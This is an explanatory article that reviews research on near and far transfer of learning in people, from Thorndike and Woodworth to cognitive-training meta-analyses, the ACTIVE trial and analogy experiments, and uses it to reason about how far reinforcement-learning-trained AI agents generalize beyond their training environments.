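# What research on human transfer of learning says about how far trained AI agents will generalize

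## What are near and far transfer, and why do AI forecasters care?

Transfer of learning is the effect that practice at one task has on performance at another. For example, someone who can drive a car learns to drive a van quickly. Whether studying Latin makes people better thinkers in general is a much more disputed question about transfer. Psychologists have run experiments on such questions since the start of the twentieth century. Developers of AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks over many steps, now face them too. They train their agents on large collections of practice tasks and hope that this improves performance on other tasks.

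At Carnegie Mellon University, the psychologists Chase and Ericsson (1979) spent eighteen months training one man, S.F., to repeat strings of random digits read aloud at one per second. His span started at an ordinary seven digits and reached 70 after a little over 200 hours of practice. S.F. was a good long-distance runner, and he had taught himself to turn the digits into race times. For example, 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. When the researchers switched him to letters for a session three months into the practice, his span dropped to about six consonants.

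In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran a comparable experiment on a small language model. Training it to shop on a simulated retail website raised its score there from about 15 to 88 out of 100. They then tested it, without further training, in four other simulated settings: answering questions with a search engine, crafting items in a text game based on Minecraft, doing household chores and finding its way around a grid world. Its scores in those settings rose by 6 points on average, which is better than S.F. did with letters but far less than the gain of about 73 points in shopping.

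### Near and far

Near transfer is improvement on tasks that closely resemble the trained one. Far transfer is improvement on tasks that share little with it in content, setting or format. In *Cognitive Training*, Gobet and Sala (2022) give algebra helping with geometry as an example of near transfer and algebra helping with Chinese as an example of far transfer. They put the average far-transfer effect of programmes such as memory exercises and music lessons at zero.

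Cases between geometry and Chinese are harder to classify as near or far. In *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, Barnett and Ceci (2002) argued that the long dispute over whether far transfer happens had lasted because researchers were comparing unlike studies, and they proposed nine dimensions for sorting them. Three describe what carries over: the kind of skill (from a fixed routine to a general principle), the kind of improvement (speed, accuracy or a better approach) and the demand on memory (whether someone tells the learner which skill to use, or the learner has to think of it unprompted). The other six describe the distance between practice and test: knowledge domain, physical setting, time, function (what the task is for), social setting and format.

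S.F.'s switch to letters makes one example. For another, the National Research Council's *Learning and Transfer* (2000) recounts that some Brazilian street children could do arithmetic while selling goods but could not answer similar problems in a school context. On the six distance dimensions the two cases look roughly like this:

| Distance in | Digits to letters | Street selling to school arithmetic |
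|---|---|---|
| Knowledge domain | Small: both are strings of symbols | Small: similar sums |
| Physical setting | None: same experiment | Large: street and classroom |
| Time | Small | Probably small |
| Function | None: a memory test both times | Large: earning money and answering a teacher |
| Social setting | None | Large: bargaining with customers and working alone |
| Format | Small: spoken lists both times | Large: real goods and set problems |

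By this measure, the letter task was about as near as a new task can get, but S.F.'s practice still didn't help him. His routine depended on turning numbers into race times, which he couldn't do with consonants. The children had the opposite problem, since the arithmetic was much the same but nearly everything around it had changed. Because a task can be near in some ways and far in others, Barnett and Ceci consider it misguided to look for a single effect size for far transfer.

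Some of the six dimensions hardly apply to software. A model's skills don't fade with time after training, and its physical surroundings don't affect them. Knowledge domain and format do matter. Xi and colleagues found that the weak transfer between their settings went along with differences in background knowledge and in the form of the agent's observations and actions. Transfer between two shopping sites that sell the same shoes may be quite far for an agent if one site takes clicks and the other takes typed commands.

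### How developers make an agent

In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict very large amounts of text and so picks up facts, languages and a good deal of programming. By the end, it has read plenty of text about online shops, but nobody has yet rewarded it for buying the right product.

Reinforcement learning (RL) adds that reward. The model tries a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make the actions in high-scoring attempts more probable. Xi and colleagues had their model try each task eight times. Their algorithm counts an attempt as good only if it scored better than the model's other attempts at the same task. When all eight attempts fail equally, the model learns nothing from that task because no attempt scored better than the rest.

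The attempts take place in a training environment, a simulated setting with tasks, tools and an automatic grader. Some environments are tiny. In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the arcade game Snake. The model received a picture and a text description of a 10-by-10 board and had to name the best and worst next moves. A correct answer earned 1 point, and using the required format earned another 0.1.

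Environments for office work are much bigger. A speaker in Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat* says that one includes all the messages, slides and spreadsheets a real company would have, close copies of popular applications such as Salesforce, and tasks, each with a prompt and a verifier that checks the result. Sequoia is a venture capital firm with an obvious interest in the business. Barber and Denain, in the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, cite a September 2025 news report that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had discussed spending over $1 billion on RL environments in the following year.

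Tasks or environments that were part of training are held-in, and all others are held-out. For the shopping agent, the web shop was held-in and the grid world was held-out. Some held-out tasks are closer to the training tasks than others. Xie and colleagues tested their game-trained models on seven Atari games and on MathVista, a set of maths problems with pictures. Both were held-out, but another arcade game is more similar to Snake than a geometry question is. The model trained on Snake still improved slightly on MathVista, from 68.0 to 70.7. A held-out task may well have been covered in the model's pretraining text. The term means only that the model has not been trained on that task for reward.

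### Two ways to measure transfer

The transfer ratio is the gain on untrained tasks divided by the gain on the trained task, both in score points:

transfer ratio = held-out gain ÷ held-in gain

For the shopping agent, this ratio is 6.29 ÷ 72.56, or about 0.09. A ratio of 1 would mean the agent improved as much elsewhere as in the shop, and a negative ratio would mean training made it worse elsewhere.

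Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, use a similar measure called the Transferability Index. It divides percentage gains over the starting score, rather than the point gains used in the transfer ratio, and multiplies the result by 100. Such numbers can be misleading. For example, one of their models, which learned maths by imitating another model's solutions, got an index of 741.5 for transfer from maths to other kinds of reasoning. Taken at face value, this means its percentage gain was more than seven times as large in other kinds of reasoning as in maths.

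The model's transfer index was high because the denominator, its maths gain, was small. Its average maths score rose only from 27.7 to 32.3. Nearly all of the numerator came from a single planning test, where its score rose from 10.7 to 69.3, or almost 550 percent. It got worse on two of the other three tests. Measuring the gains in score points removes the inflated percentages, but the ratio is still about 3 because the maths gain is still small. A transfer ratio therefore means little unless the two gains used to calculate it are reported with it.

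A deeper problem is that the ratio depends on how well the agent does a new task before practising it. The National Research Council describes a series of experiments in which the psychologists Singley and Anderson taught students several text editors, one after another. They measured how much time students saved in learning an editor by having learned others first. Students learned the later editors faster, but transfer to a second editor was much greater on the second day with it than on the first, so a test on the first day would have missed much of the benefit.

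Savings capture this. They are the share of training that a new task no longer needs because of earlier training on other tasks. If a model needs N attempts to reach some target score without the earlier training, and M attempts with it, then

savings = 1 − M ÷ N

The transfer ratio and savings can differ widely, as an invented example shows. Suppose a lab trains an agent to book flights, and its score on that task rises from 20 to 80. Its score on spreadsheet tasks, which it has never practised, rises from 1 to 2. The transfer ratio is 1 ÷ 60, or about 0.02. Judged by that ratio alone, almost nothing transferred. The lab then trains the agent on spreadsheets too, and it reaches a score of 70 after 3,000 attempts. The same model without the flight training would need 10,000 attempts, so the savings are 70 percent.

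This could easily happen. Booking flights may have taught the agent to read error messages and check its work, which is useful for spreadsheets, but not what a spreadsheet command looks like. It therefore fails almost every spreadsheet task until it learns the commands with a little practice. In RL, an agent that succeeds twice in a hundred attempts also gets something to learn from about twice as often as one that succeeds once, so a difference that looks like noise on a test can speed up early training considerably.

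Savings also have drawbacks. Researchers have to train the model on the second task twice, once with the earlier practice and once without, and the measured savings can change with the target score. Savings also exclude whatever pretraining contributed, since both versions of the model start with it.

### Escape velocity and plateau

Forecasters want to know how savings change as labs train their models on more tasks. In one regime, escape velocity (a term from an online forum comment about AI timelines), each new task needs less extra training than the last, until a few examples are enough. A user could then put the examples in the prompt, and the model would learn the task without any change to its weights, which is known as in-context learning. In the other regime, a plateau, savings stop growing, so each new task still needs its own training even if labs keep adding tasks.

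Suppose every task would take 10,000 attempts to learn from scratch. If savings plateau at 60 percent, each task takes 4,000 attempts, and every thousand tasks add another 4 million. If instead each task takes 1 percent fewer attempts than the one before it, the 690th task takes about ten, and the total never passes 1 million, however many tasks the lab adds. Savings in this second case also stand at about 60 percent around the ninetieth task, so a forecaster who measured them at that moment would need the trend, not just the level, to know which case applied.

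AI agents could keep becoming more capable even if transfer stops improving. If a lab's agents can't do tax returns, the lab can build an environment for tax returns and include it in the next training run, then do the same for insurance claims. With enough money and patience, this could cover a large share of paid work without any far transfer. If AI takes over building the environments, the process could speed up and each new skill would be cheaper to add, even with savings, as defined here, unchanged.

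The regimes differ in how well agents do work that labs haven't yet trained them for. On a plateau, agents improve skill by skill as labs spend money on training, and they learn work that is rare or hard to grade automatically late or not at all. A forecaster could then learn a lot from a list of the training environments being built. Under escape velocity, that list would be a poor guide because agents would soon be doing jobs that weren't on it.

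## How often does far transfer occur in people?

In the nineteenth century, teachers often defended Latin and geometry as exercise for the mind. Pupils might forget the subject, but they would supposedly keep a better memory and sharper attention. The American psychologists Thorndike and Woodworth tested this idea on much smaller skills in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function* (1901). In the first part of the paper, six people practised estimating the areas of rectangles between 10 and 100 square centimetres. They learned the true area after each guess, and became a good deal more accurate over one to two thousand guesses. Before and after the practice, they also estimated the areas of various other shapes. All but one improved less on these than on shapes like the ones they had practised, and some didn't improve at all.

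Their skill was uneven even among the rectangles. One person's typical error was 6.2 square centimetres for areas of 41 square centimetres, but only 3.1 for areas of 42. With ten guesses at each size, that difference could easily be luck, so Thorndike and Woodworth calculated how many such jumps chance would produce. Four of the six sets of guesses they examined had far more jumps than that.

They concluded that practice probably carries over only where two tasks have "identical elements". An element could be a piece of knowledge, such as what a rectangle of 49 square centimetres looks like, which someone can compare with a triangle. It could also be a habit. The participant who broke the pattern had noticed a tendency to guess too low, and correcting for that helps with any shape. In another experiment, people practised marking every word on a page that contained both *e* and *s*. Afterwards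 they were better at finding words with *e* and *r*, which share a letter with the practised pair, than words with *a* and *n*.

The theory predicts that near transfer will be common and far transfer rare. It is hard to refute because nobody has a list of elements to check in advance, and when practice carries over, one can usually find something the two tasks had in common. Thorndike and Woodworth also acknowledged that their evidence was incomplete, since they had measured how well people did on a second task but not how much faster earlier practice helped them learn it. Most later research hasn't measured this either.

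In a 1993 book chapter, "The Case for the Prosecution", the psychologist Douglas Detterman reviewed the field and wrote that almost all reviewers agreed that little transfer occurs. He also objected to many of the reported successes because the experimenters had told their subjects, or strongly hinted, that the earlier material would help, which he considered following instructions rather than transfer. In some well-known experiments with analogous problems, for instance, most people missed the connection until someone pointed it out. He advised teachers, "if you want people to learn something, teach it to them" (quoted on the economics site Econlib, 2011).

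This criticism of the experiments is a little harsh. A hint doesn't supply a skill, so someone who can solve the new problem after a reminder has learned something that carries over, even if they didn't think of it unprompted. But in a new situation, there is often nobody around who knows which earlier lesson applies and can give that reminder.

### Arithmetic in the market and at school

Sometimes a reminder doesn't help either. The 1980s research on Brazilian street sellers involved only five children. *Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics* (Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,436 children who worked in markets in Kolkata and Delhi, and 471 schoolchildren with no selling experience.

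In Kolkata, researchers posed as customers and bought unusual quantities of goods from 201 children. A researcher might ask for 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilogram and 1.4 kilograms of onions at 15 rupees a kilogram, then pay the 37-rupee total with a 200-rupee note. Between 95 and 98 percent of the children got each sale right by their second try, mostly in their heads. The researchers then gave the children a standard Indian school test. Only 32 percent could divide a three-digit number by a single digit, although at most 13 percent had left school before the end of the grade that teaches it.

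In Delhi the researchers also tested schoolchildren, who sold goods in a pretend market:

| Correct answers in Delhi | Market children | Schoolchildren |
|---|---|---|
| Three sales, real or pretend | 96–99% | 51–69% |
| Written subtraction | 51% | 76% |
| Written division | 15% | 56% |
| Shopping word problem, first try, no paper | 36% | 1% |

The word problem comes from a later round with different children. The schoolchildren's results for the three sales overstate their skill, since they could use pen and paper and take as long as they liked. When Banerjee and colleagues later took away the paper and set a time limit, only 10 percent of a new group gave the right change.

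The market children's results on division problems exaggerate their trouble with school arithmetic. Selling onions takes multiplication, addition and subtraction, but hardly any division, so the children may have had little practice at it. Subtraction is a fairer comparison. Nearly all the Kolkata children could give change from a large note, but only 54 percent passed the two-digit subtraction on the school test.

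Banerjee and colleagues tested several other explanations. Paying children for correct answers made no detectable difference. Encouraging the market children lowered their stress but didn't improve their arithmetic. The researchers also gave some market children a hint that they could think of an abstract sum as a market problem, and others a hint that they could round the numbers, but neither group did noticeably better. Schoolchildren who got a hint about how to break down the shopping problem did no better than those who just got a second chance.

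Many market children simplified the sums, for example by working out 11 × 43 as 10 × 43 plus another 43. Schoolchildren relied on written methods that they had only half mastered, and some wrote out 24 × 8 as a column of eight 24s. Banerjee and colleagues think that school-style questions led the market children to use school methods too, which they knew even less well than the schoolchildren did. That would explain why a child who has a good method for a sum can still get it wrong.

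The gap was much smaller in one of their experiments, which presented addition and multiplication problems with the same numbers either in a concrete setting or as bare sums. Market children got 72 percent of the concrete problems and 64 percent of the bare ones right, while schoolchildren got 73 and 78 percent. So market children did better with concrete problems and schoolchildren with bare sums, but wording can't account for most of the gap between the market stall and the school test. Comparisons between the groups need some caution, because children weren't randomly assigned to work or study and the Delhi schoolchildren were about a year ahead in school. This doesn't affect the comparison between the same market child's performance at the stall and on the test.

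### Training abilities that many tasks share

If skills mostly don't transfer beyond the setting where people learned them, training an ability that many tasks use might help more widely. The obvious candidate is working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it. People with more of it tend to do better at reasoning, at school and at work. Thorndike and Woodworth's theory would allow for transfer from this training if working memory were an element common to all those tasks and practice could increase it.

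Jaeggi and colleagues (2008) trained young adults on a task called dual n-back, in which a person follows two streams of items at once, such as letters and positions on a screen, and responds whenever an item matches the one a set number of steps earlier. They reported that the trained group improved more than an untrained group on a test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. In a sentence that Gobet and Sala quote, they concluded that people could raise their fluid intelligence "without practicing the testing tasks themselves", which would be far transfer.

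The untrained group, however, had done nothing between the two tests. A passive control group like that accounts for the fact that most people do better the second time they take a test, but it doesn't account for expectations. People who have trained for weeks expect to have improved and may try harder on the final test, while people who only waited have no such reason to. An active control group spends the same weeks on another demanding task, such as searching for shapes on a screen. Suppose trained people gain 5 points on a reasoning test, people who waited gain 3, and people who did the other task also gain 5. In a study with only the waiting group, the training would appear to add 2 points, even though it added nothing beyond what the other task did.

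In *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, Sala, Aksayli and colleagues (2019) tried to find out what remains once such problems are removed. A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies and gives the more precise ones more weight. They ran a second-order meta-analysis, which combines the averages of separate meta-analyses. It covered 14 meta-analyses with 332 samples, 1,555 measured effects and 21,968 participants. The second step tests whether the averages differ by more than chance would produce. If they don't, there is no reason to think that one programme or age group benefits more than another.

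The first of three models covered near transfer from working-memory training to other memory tasks (99 samples). The second covered far transfer from the same kind of training to abilities such as reasoning, language and processing speed (119 samples). The third added far transfer from video games, music, chess and exergames, which combine physical exercise with cognitive games, for a total of 233 samples. Each effect is the extra improvement of the trained group over the control group, in standard deviations. On an IQ scale one standard deviation is 15 points, so an effect of 0.12 is 1.8 points.

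| Average effect (standard deviations) | All studies | Corrected for publication bias | Active controls only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near transfer, working-memory training | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Far transfer, working-memory training | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Far transfer, all programmes | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

Near transfer therefore remained after every correction. It also varied between groups, and before any correction it was larger in typically developing children (0.45) than in adults (0.20). For far transfer, chance could explain all the differences between the averages of the separate meta-analyses.

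The correction for publication bias adjusts for journals' tendency to publish positive results. The typical study in this field had about 20 people per group, which is enough to reliably detect only a very large effect of 0.8 or 0.9 standard deviations. Detecting a more realistic effect of 0.3 would take about 175 people per group. Small studies therefore tend to find significant results only when they overestimate the effect. If the small studies in a collection show larger benefits than the big ones, the main correction method fits a line to that pattern and extends it to estimate what a perfectly precise study would find.

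The weakest part of the analysis is how it chose between estimates. When the method gave no clear sign of a real effect, Sala and colleagues generally chose the estimate closest to zero, which makes an overall result of zero more likely. For action video games with active controls, for example, the plain average was 0.10 and one correction gave −0.43, which would mean that the games did serious damage. Sala and colleagues settled on −0.01. But the plain average across all programmes with active controls doesn't depend on these choices. It is 0.04, or about half an IQ point, which is practically no different from zero.

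They go further and call the absence of far transfer an invariant of human cognition, which is more than their data can support. The analysis covers only effects measured immediately after training, not delayed benefits or savings in later learning. Most of the programmes lasted weeks or months, so they are a poor guide to the effects of years of study.

Near transfer may also be less impressive than it looks. S.F., the runner, learned to recall 70 digits, but his results with letters showed that his memory had not grown. Sala and colleagues suspect that people in working-memory training may also be learning tricks that work on similar memory tests. If their working memory had grown, their reasoning should have improved too.

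### Chess and music

Chess and music have a better reputation than n-back, partly because good players and musicians often seem clever in general. Sala and colleagues suggest another explanation, that people with high cognitive ability learn most things faster and so are more likely to excel at several.

Music training had the largest average far-transfer effect of any programme, 0.19 across 36 samples of children and young adolescents. In the 18 samples with an active control group, the average effect was 0.03.

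The evidence on chess is much thinner. Gobet and Sala excluded 18 of the 24 studies in an earlier meta-analysis, mostly because they used questionnaires, had no test before the lessons or let participants choose whether to play chess. They added three others, and the resulting nine studies had an average effect of 0.13 standard deviations. Only three of the nine had active controls, and those averaged 0.05, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.25. That interval is compatible with no benefit, but also with a benefit of a quarter of a standard deviation, which many schools would welcome. Gobet and Sala acknowledge that there have been too few such studies of chess.

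### What defenders of cognitive training reply

Supporters of far transfer also have meta-analyses, such as Au and colleagues (2015), which estimated that n-back training improves fluid intelligence with an effect size of 0.24. According to Sala and colleagues, a later reanalysis found that the effect disappears in studies with active controls.

The evidence on action video games is harder to interpret. Bediou and colleagues (2018) estimated the games' average effect on cognitive skills at 0.34. Sala and colleagues object that these results are lopsided in the way publication bias would produce, and that the corrections in Bediou and colleagues' own paper support this. In Sala and colleagues' data the average was only 0.08, but unlike the average for music, it didn't shrink when they kept only studies with active controls. So participants' expectations probably don't produce this effect,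 and the case against it rests mainly on publication bias. The effect may also be nearer transfer than it sounds, because a fast shooting game and a laboratory test of visual attention both require people to pick out objects quickly in a cluttered scene.

A more basic objection is to averaging different programmes together. In a 2019 paper, 48 cognitive-training researchers argued that every programme is different and will have its own pattern of effects. Barnett and Ceci similarly objected to looking for a single effect size for far transfer. On this view, an average of zero could include some programmes that work.

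Gobet and Sala answer with an example from a statistics textbook. A computer generated 30 studies of the link between job satisfaction and commitment to an employer, each with about 40 people and the same true correlation of 0.33. The resulting correlations run from −0.10 to 0.56, and 19 of them are statistically significant. The computer also assigned the organisations' features at random, yet 83 percent of the correlations are significant among large organisations and 50 percent among small ones, a difference that seems to call for a theory of why size matters. Gobet and Sala think that cognitive-training researchers have been explaining the same kind of noise.

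The evidence on far transfer is good, since the results showed almost no variation beyond what chance would produce. But the test for variation isn't very sensitive. Chess, exergames and video games for older adults each had only about ten samples, so the test could have missed one modestly effective programme.

Pahor and colleagues (2022) argued more specifically that near transfer mediates far transfer. On their account, n-back training improves people's reasoning to the extent that it first makes them better at a version of n-back they haven't practised. Many trainees don't improve even on that version, so an average over everyone would hide the benefit. But researchers can randomize who trains, not who improves, so those who gain on both tests might simply have been more motivated, or have slept badly before the first session and well before the last. The average effect also leaves little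 room for a hidden group of beneficiaries. If a quarter of trainees gained 0.2 standard deviations and the rest gained nothing, the average would be 0.05, already more than the 0.03 that Sala and colleagues found with active controls.

### The ACTIVE trial and dementia

The best evidence for lasting benefits comes from ACTIVE (Advanced Cognitive Training for Independent and Vital Elderly), a trial of 2,802 Americans aged 65 and over that began in 1998. Researchers randomly assigned participants to training in memory, reasoning or speed of processing, or to a control group that had no contact with trainers. The training took up to ten sessions of 60 to 75 minutes over five or six weeks. People in the speed group practised finding objects that appeared on a screen for shorter and shorter times.

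Immediately after training, 87 percent of the speed group had reliably improved at the kind of task they had practised, as had 74 percent of the reasoning group and 26 percent of the memory group. The speed and reasoning groups kept an advantage in their own area for ten years, but this is still near transfer.

Claims of far transfer rest on other outcomes. According to UF Health, the University of Florida's medical centre, trained participants reported less difficulty with cooking, taking medication and managing money after five years than the control group did. The participants knew they had received training, so expectations could have influenced their reports. *Effects of Computerized Cognitive Training on Vesicular Acetylcholine Transporter Levels*, a paper on a commercial descendant of the speed exercise, lists many further benefits from ACTIVE and other studies, including 48 percent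 fewer at-fault car crashes and 31 percent fewer falls among people at high risk. The drop in crashes is harder to attribute to expectations, but spotting objects quickly is a large part of driving, so it could be due to elements shared by the exercise and driving. In 2022, Gobet and Sala still saw no compelling evidence of far transfer in ACTIVE.

The strongest challenge to that verdict is *Impact of cognitive training on claims-based diagnosed dementia over 20 years* (Coe, Miller and colleagues, 2026), which linked 2,021 of the participants to claims records from Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. An earlier ten-year analysis had identified dementia partly from interviews and performance tests. The Medicare records contain diagnoses that doctors made independently of the trial, and they also cover people who had dropped out.

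In the control group, 239 of 491 people received a dementia diagnosis within 20 years. None of the three trained groups as a whole had a significantly lower rate. But some participants also received booster sessions 11 and 35 months after the start. People in the speed group who attended at least one booster session had a diagnosis rate about 25 percent lower than the control group's (hazard ratio 0.75, 95 percent confidence interval 0.59 to 0.95). Those who had speed training without boosters had about the same rate as the control group (hazard ratio 1.01). The US National Institutes of Health, which funded the study, announced the 25 percent figure in *Cognitive speed training over weeks may delay the diagnosis of dementia* (2026).

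The comparison behind the 25 percent figure isn't quite fair. People had to complete at least eight of the ten original sessions to qualify for boosters, and those who manage that are probably healthier and more conscientious than average. The control group had no such filter. Coe and colleagues therefore also looked only at people in the speed group who had qualified, and compared those randomly assigned to boosters with those who weren't. Those assigned to boosters had a rate about 19 percent lower, with a confidence interval from 0.66 to 1.0, which is on the edge of statistical significance. Their published analysis plan also left out the boosters, which they call an oversight, since boosters had been part of the trial's design from the beginning.

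Boosters made no significant difference in the memory and reasoning groups, which is some evidence that the effect is real. If the result came only from the kind of person who attends every session, it should have appeared in those groups too. But chance fairly often produces one positive result among several groups and comparisons, and there was no active control group to rule out a benefit from regular outings and company.

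Even if speed training does delay dementia, it isn't clear that this would be transfer. Regular exercise or a blood-pressure drug might also delay dementia, but not by transferring a skill. Speed training could likewise keep the brain healthier for longer without making anyone better at a task they hadn't practised.

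## Do varied practice, general principles or expertise make far transfer more likely in people?

Most cognitive-training programmes have people repeat one narrow exercise for a few weeks without explaining what they should learn from it. Many psychologists doubt that such practice would carry over. They expect more transfer from learning a general principle, practising on varied examples, or becoming expert enough to understand why a method works.

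### General principles

The best-known experiments on general principles use a puzzle by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A patient has a stomach tumour that surgeons can't remove. Strong rays can destroy it, but they also destroy the healthy tissue they pass through, and weaker rays affect neither. One solution, which few people think of, is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions at once, so that they add up only where they meet.

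Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, gave students a story with the same solution as the tumour problem. A general wants to capture a fortress, but the roads have mines that explode only under a large force. He splits his army into small groups and sends each down a different road so that they all arrive together. Of 50 students who saw only the tumour problem, 8 percent found the solution, which uses many weak rays. Of 47 who had the story in front of them and were told to use it, 76 percent found at least part of the solution.

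Far fewer students solved the problem when nobody told them the story was relevant. In another experiment, students memorised the general's story and two unrelated ones for what they thought was a memory test, and then got the tumour problem. With a hint that one of the stories might help, 11 of 12 solved it. Without the hint, only 3 of 15 did, and two of those three said they hadn't considered using the stories. When students had memorised only the general's story, 41 percent solved the problem without a hint and another 35 percent after one. Some students read the story halfway through their work on the tumour problem, and most of them still missed the connection.

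So these students could apply the general's method quite easily, but often didn't notice that it applied. The Indian market children had a different difficulty, since hints didn't help them.

In a 1983 follow-up, Gick and Holyoak tried to make the connection easier to notice. Stating the principle after the story or adding a diagram of it made little difference. People did better when they also read a second story, in which a fire chief has a ring of people throw buckets of water on a blaze all at once, and were asked to write down how the two stories were alike. This was meant to get them to form a schema, a description of a kind of problem that leaves out its surface details. People whose descriptions contained more of the shared solution were more likely to solve the tumour problem.

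In *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) tested whether the benefit came from comparing the stories or just from having an extra one, and whether it lasted. About 10 percent of students solve the tumour problem without a story.

| What students did before the tumour problem | Solved without a hint | Solved in total, including after a hint |
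|---|---|---|
| Read two stories, no comparison | 16% | 74% |
| Compared two stories | 47% | 68% |
| Compared two stories, then spent 30 minutes on an unrelated questionnaire | 11% | 71% |
| Compared two stories a week earlier | 7% | 47% |
| Compared three stories a week earlier, with detailed questions and a reworded problem | 74% | 91% |

Comparing the stories clearly helped, but half an hour on an unrelated questionnaire removed the benefit. Waiting a week was hardly any worse, so the change of context probably did more harm than the delay. The results after a hint show that the students still knew the method.

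The last row is the most encouraging result in this line of research, but the students had a lot of help. In some of the questions, the researchers asked directly why it mattered that the soldiers, or the water, arrived at the same time. They also added a mention of rays reaching the tumour "all at once" to the tumour problem. Only 23 students took part, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the third story from that of the better questions. The researchers also knew which problem was coming, so they could direct attention to the one feature that would matter, which a teacher preparing pupils for unknown problems can't do.

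The link between good schemas and success is also uncertain. With the reworded problem and a delay, 40 percent of students who had described some part of the shared solution solved the problem without a hint, compared with 6 percent of those who hadn't. In an earlier version with the original wording, the two groups did about equally badly. Researchers can't randomly assign people to have a good insight, so those who write better comparisons may simply be better at this kind of puzzle.

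People notice an analogy much more easily when the problems look alike. Holyoak and Koh (1987), in *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer*, tested 21 students whose psychology textbook had explained the ray solution. Three to seven days after the class discussion, the students came to a laboratory and got a problem that resembles the ray problem more than the army story does. They had to repair the filament of a sealed light bulb with a laser that would shatter the glass at full strength. Without any hint, 81 percent thought of using several weak lasers, compared with 10 percent of students whose textbook didn't cover the ray problem.

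People therefore seem to search their memory by surface features, at least in the laboratory. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Analogy* notes that researchers later disputed this. For example, Blanchette and Dunbar (2000) asked people to think up analogies for a political debate about government deficits, and most of the analogies came from topics other than politics and finance. But thinking of any distant comparison is easier than recalling the one story that solves a problem.

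### Algebra, physics and statistics

Puzzles about generals are a poor imitation of education, in which people spend weeks or years on a principle. Bassok and Holyoak (1989), in *Interdomain Transfer Between Isomorphic Topics in Algebra and Physics*, used two real school topics with the same mathematics. In an arithmetic progression, a quantity grows by a constant amount at each step, like a salary with a fixed yearly rise. Its value at step *n* is

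value = first value + (*n* − 1) × increase

A train that accelerates steadily follows the same formula. If it starts at 30 metres per second and gains 5 every second, its speed at the start of the seventh second is 30 + 6 × 5 = 60 metres per second. Textbooks usually teach the topics separately and don't mention the connection.

Twelve able ninth-graders studied one of the two topics until they had mastered it. The next day they got problems from the other topic, which they were told were a pretest for a new chapter. Those who had learned algebra used their new method on 13 of 18 physics problems and talked about the problems as if they were familiar. Those who had learned physics used their method on only 2 of 18 algebra problems, and the same student solved both.

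Bassok and Holyoak attribute the difference to students having learned different conditions for using the formula. Algebra students learn that it works for savings accounts, metal rods and rows of seats, so they expect the subject matter to be irrelevant. Physics students learn it with metres, seconds and moving bodies, and these become part of how they recognise a suitable problem. In a further experiment, college students in a basic algebra class transferred the method even when all their examples had been about a single topic, such as money, perhaps because years of word problems had already taught them to ignore the story. But transfer from algebra got worse when the physics problems appeared in a discussion of motion.

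The physics students got 94 percent of the algebra problems right, the same as the algebra students did in physics, by using methods they had known before the experiment. On the problem that required adding up a whole series, they took nearly four minutes, while the algebra students took about two on the matching physics problem. Scoring only the answers would have shown no difference between the groups.

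Statistics is another subject whose principles apply almost anywhere. A central principle, the law of large numbers, implies that small samples are unreliable, so one good meal is weak evidence that a restaurant is good. In *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986) found that people used statistical reasoning more often and better on everyday problems after short training sessions on this rule. People who learned it through examples from one area improved just as much in areas the examples hadn't covered.

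Two years later, Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett examined whether ordinary university courses had similar effects in *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*. They tested first-year and third-year graduate students at the University of Michigan, then retested the first-years in their third year. Training in psychology and medicine greatly improved students' reasoning about small samples and about studies without proper control groups. Chemistry training had no effect on any kind of reasoning they tested. If the gains had come merely from growing older or being at graduate school, the chemists should have improved too, although the first-year group included only about 30 of them.

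Some principles are far harder to use than others. In a well-known task, people see four cards showing A, B, 4 and 7, and choose which to turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Few people give the right answer, which is A and 7. Lehman and colleagues report that a whole course in logic didn't improve people's performance on such problems. A brief lesson on obligations did, because checking whether somebody has broken an obligation requires the same steps. People reason about permissions and duties every day, and seem able to extend rules about them much more easily than rules of formal logic.

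A more recent field experiment suggests that such gains can last. Bishop, Feltz and Conway (2026), in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Debias Reasoning*, studied 397 students, comparing undergraduates in critical thinking classes with those in other philosophy classes. The critical thinking students became much less prone to four errors, including continuing with a bad investment because of what it had already cost and treating a correlation as proof of a cause. The effects were above 0.8 standard deviations and lasted at least 16 months after the class. According to Florida State University, where Bishop teaches, the students first settled on the right rule for a type of problem and then learned to recognise the full range of cases it covers. Most people in the tumour experiments couldn't manage this second step on their own.

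These effects are many times larger than the average for working-memory training, but they are narrower, because the students learned a rule and got better at problems to which it applies. Thorndike and Woodworth could have counted the rule as an element that the problems share, much like their participant's habit of correcting for low guesses. The problems can cover very different subjects from the lessons, so the transfer is far in knowledge domain, but it is often near in format because both the lessons and the tests are mostly short written problems.

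### Varied practice

In *How variability shapes learning and generalization* (2022), Raviv, Lupyan and Green reviewed research on varied practice in fields including language, motor skills and object recognition. They separate four meanings of "varied": more examples, examples that differ more from each other, a wider range of settings, and a schedule that mixes kinds of practice instead of doing one at a time. Variety usually slows people down at first but helps them with new cases later. For instance, someone who learns foreign speech sounds from a single speaker may learn them quickly but then struggle to understand other speakers.

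If training is judged by how fast people improve during it, the less varied programme will tend to look better. However, the new cases in these studies are mostly new examples of what people practised, such as new speakers of the same language, so the benefit, though useful, is mostly near transfer.

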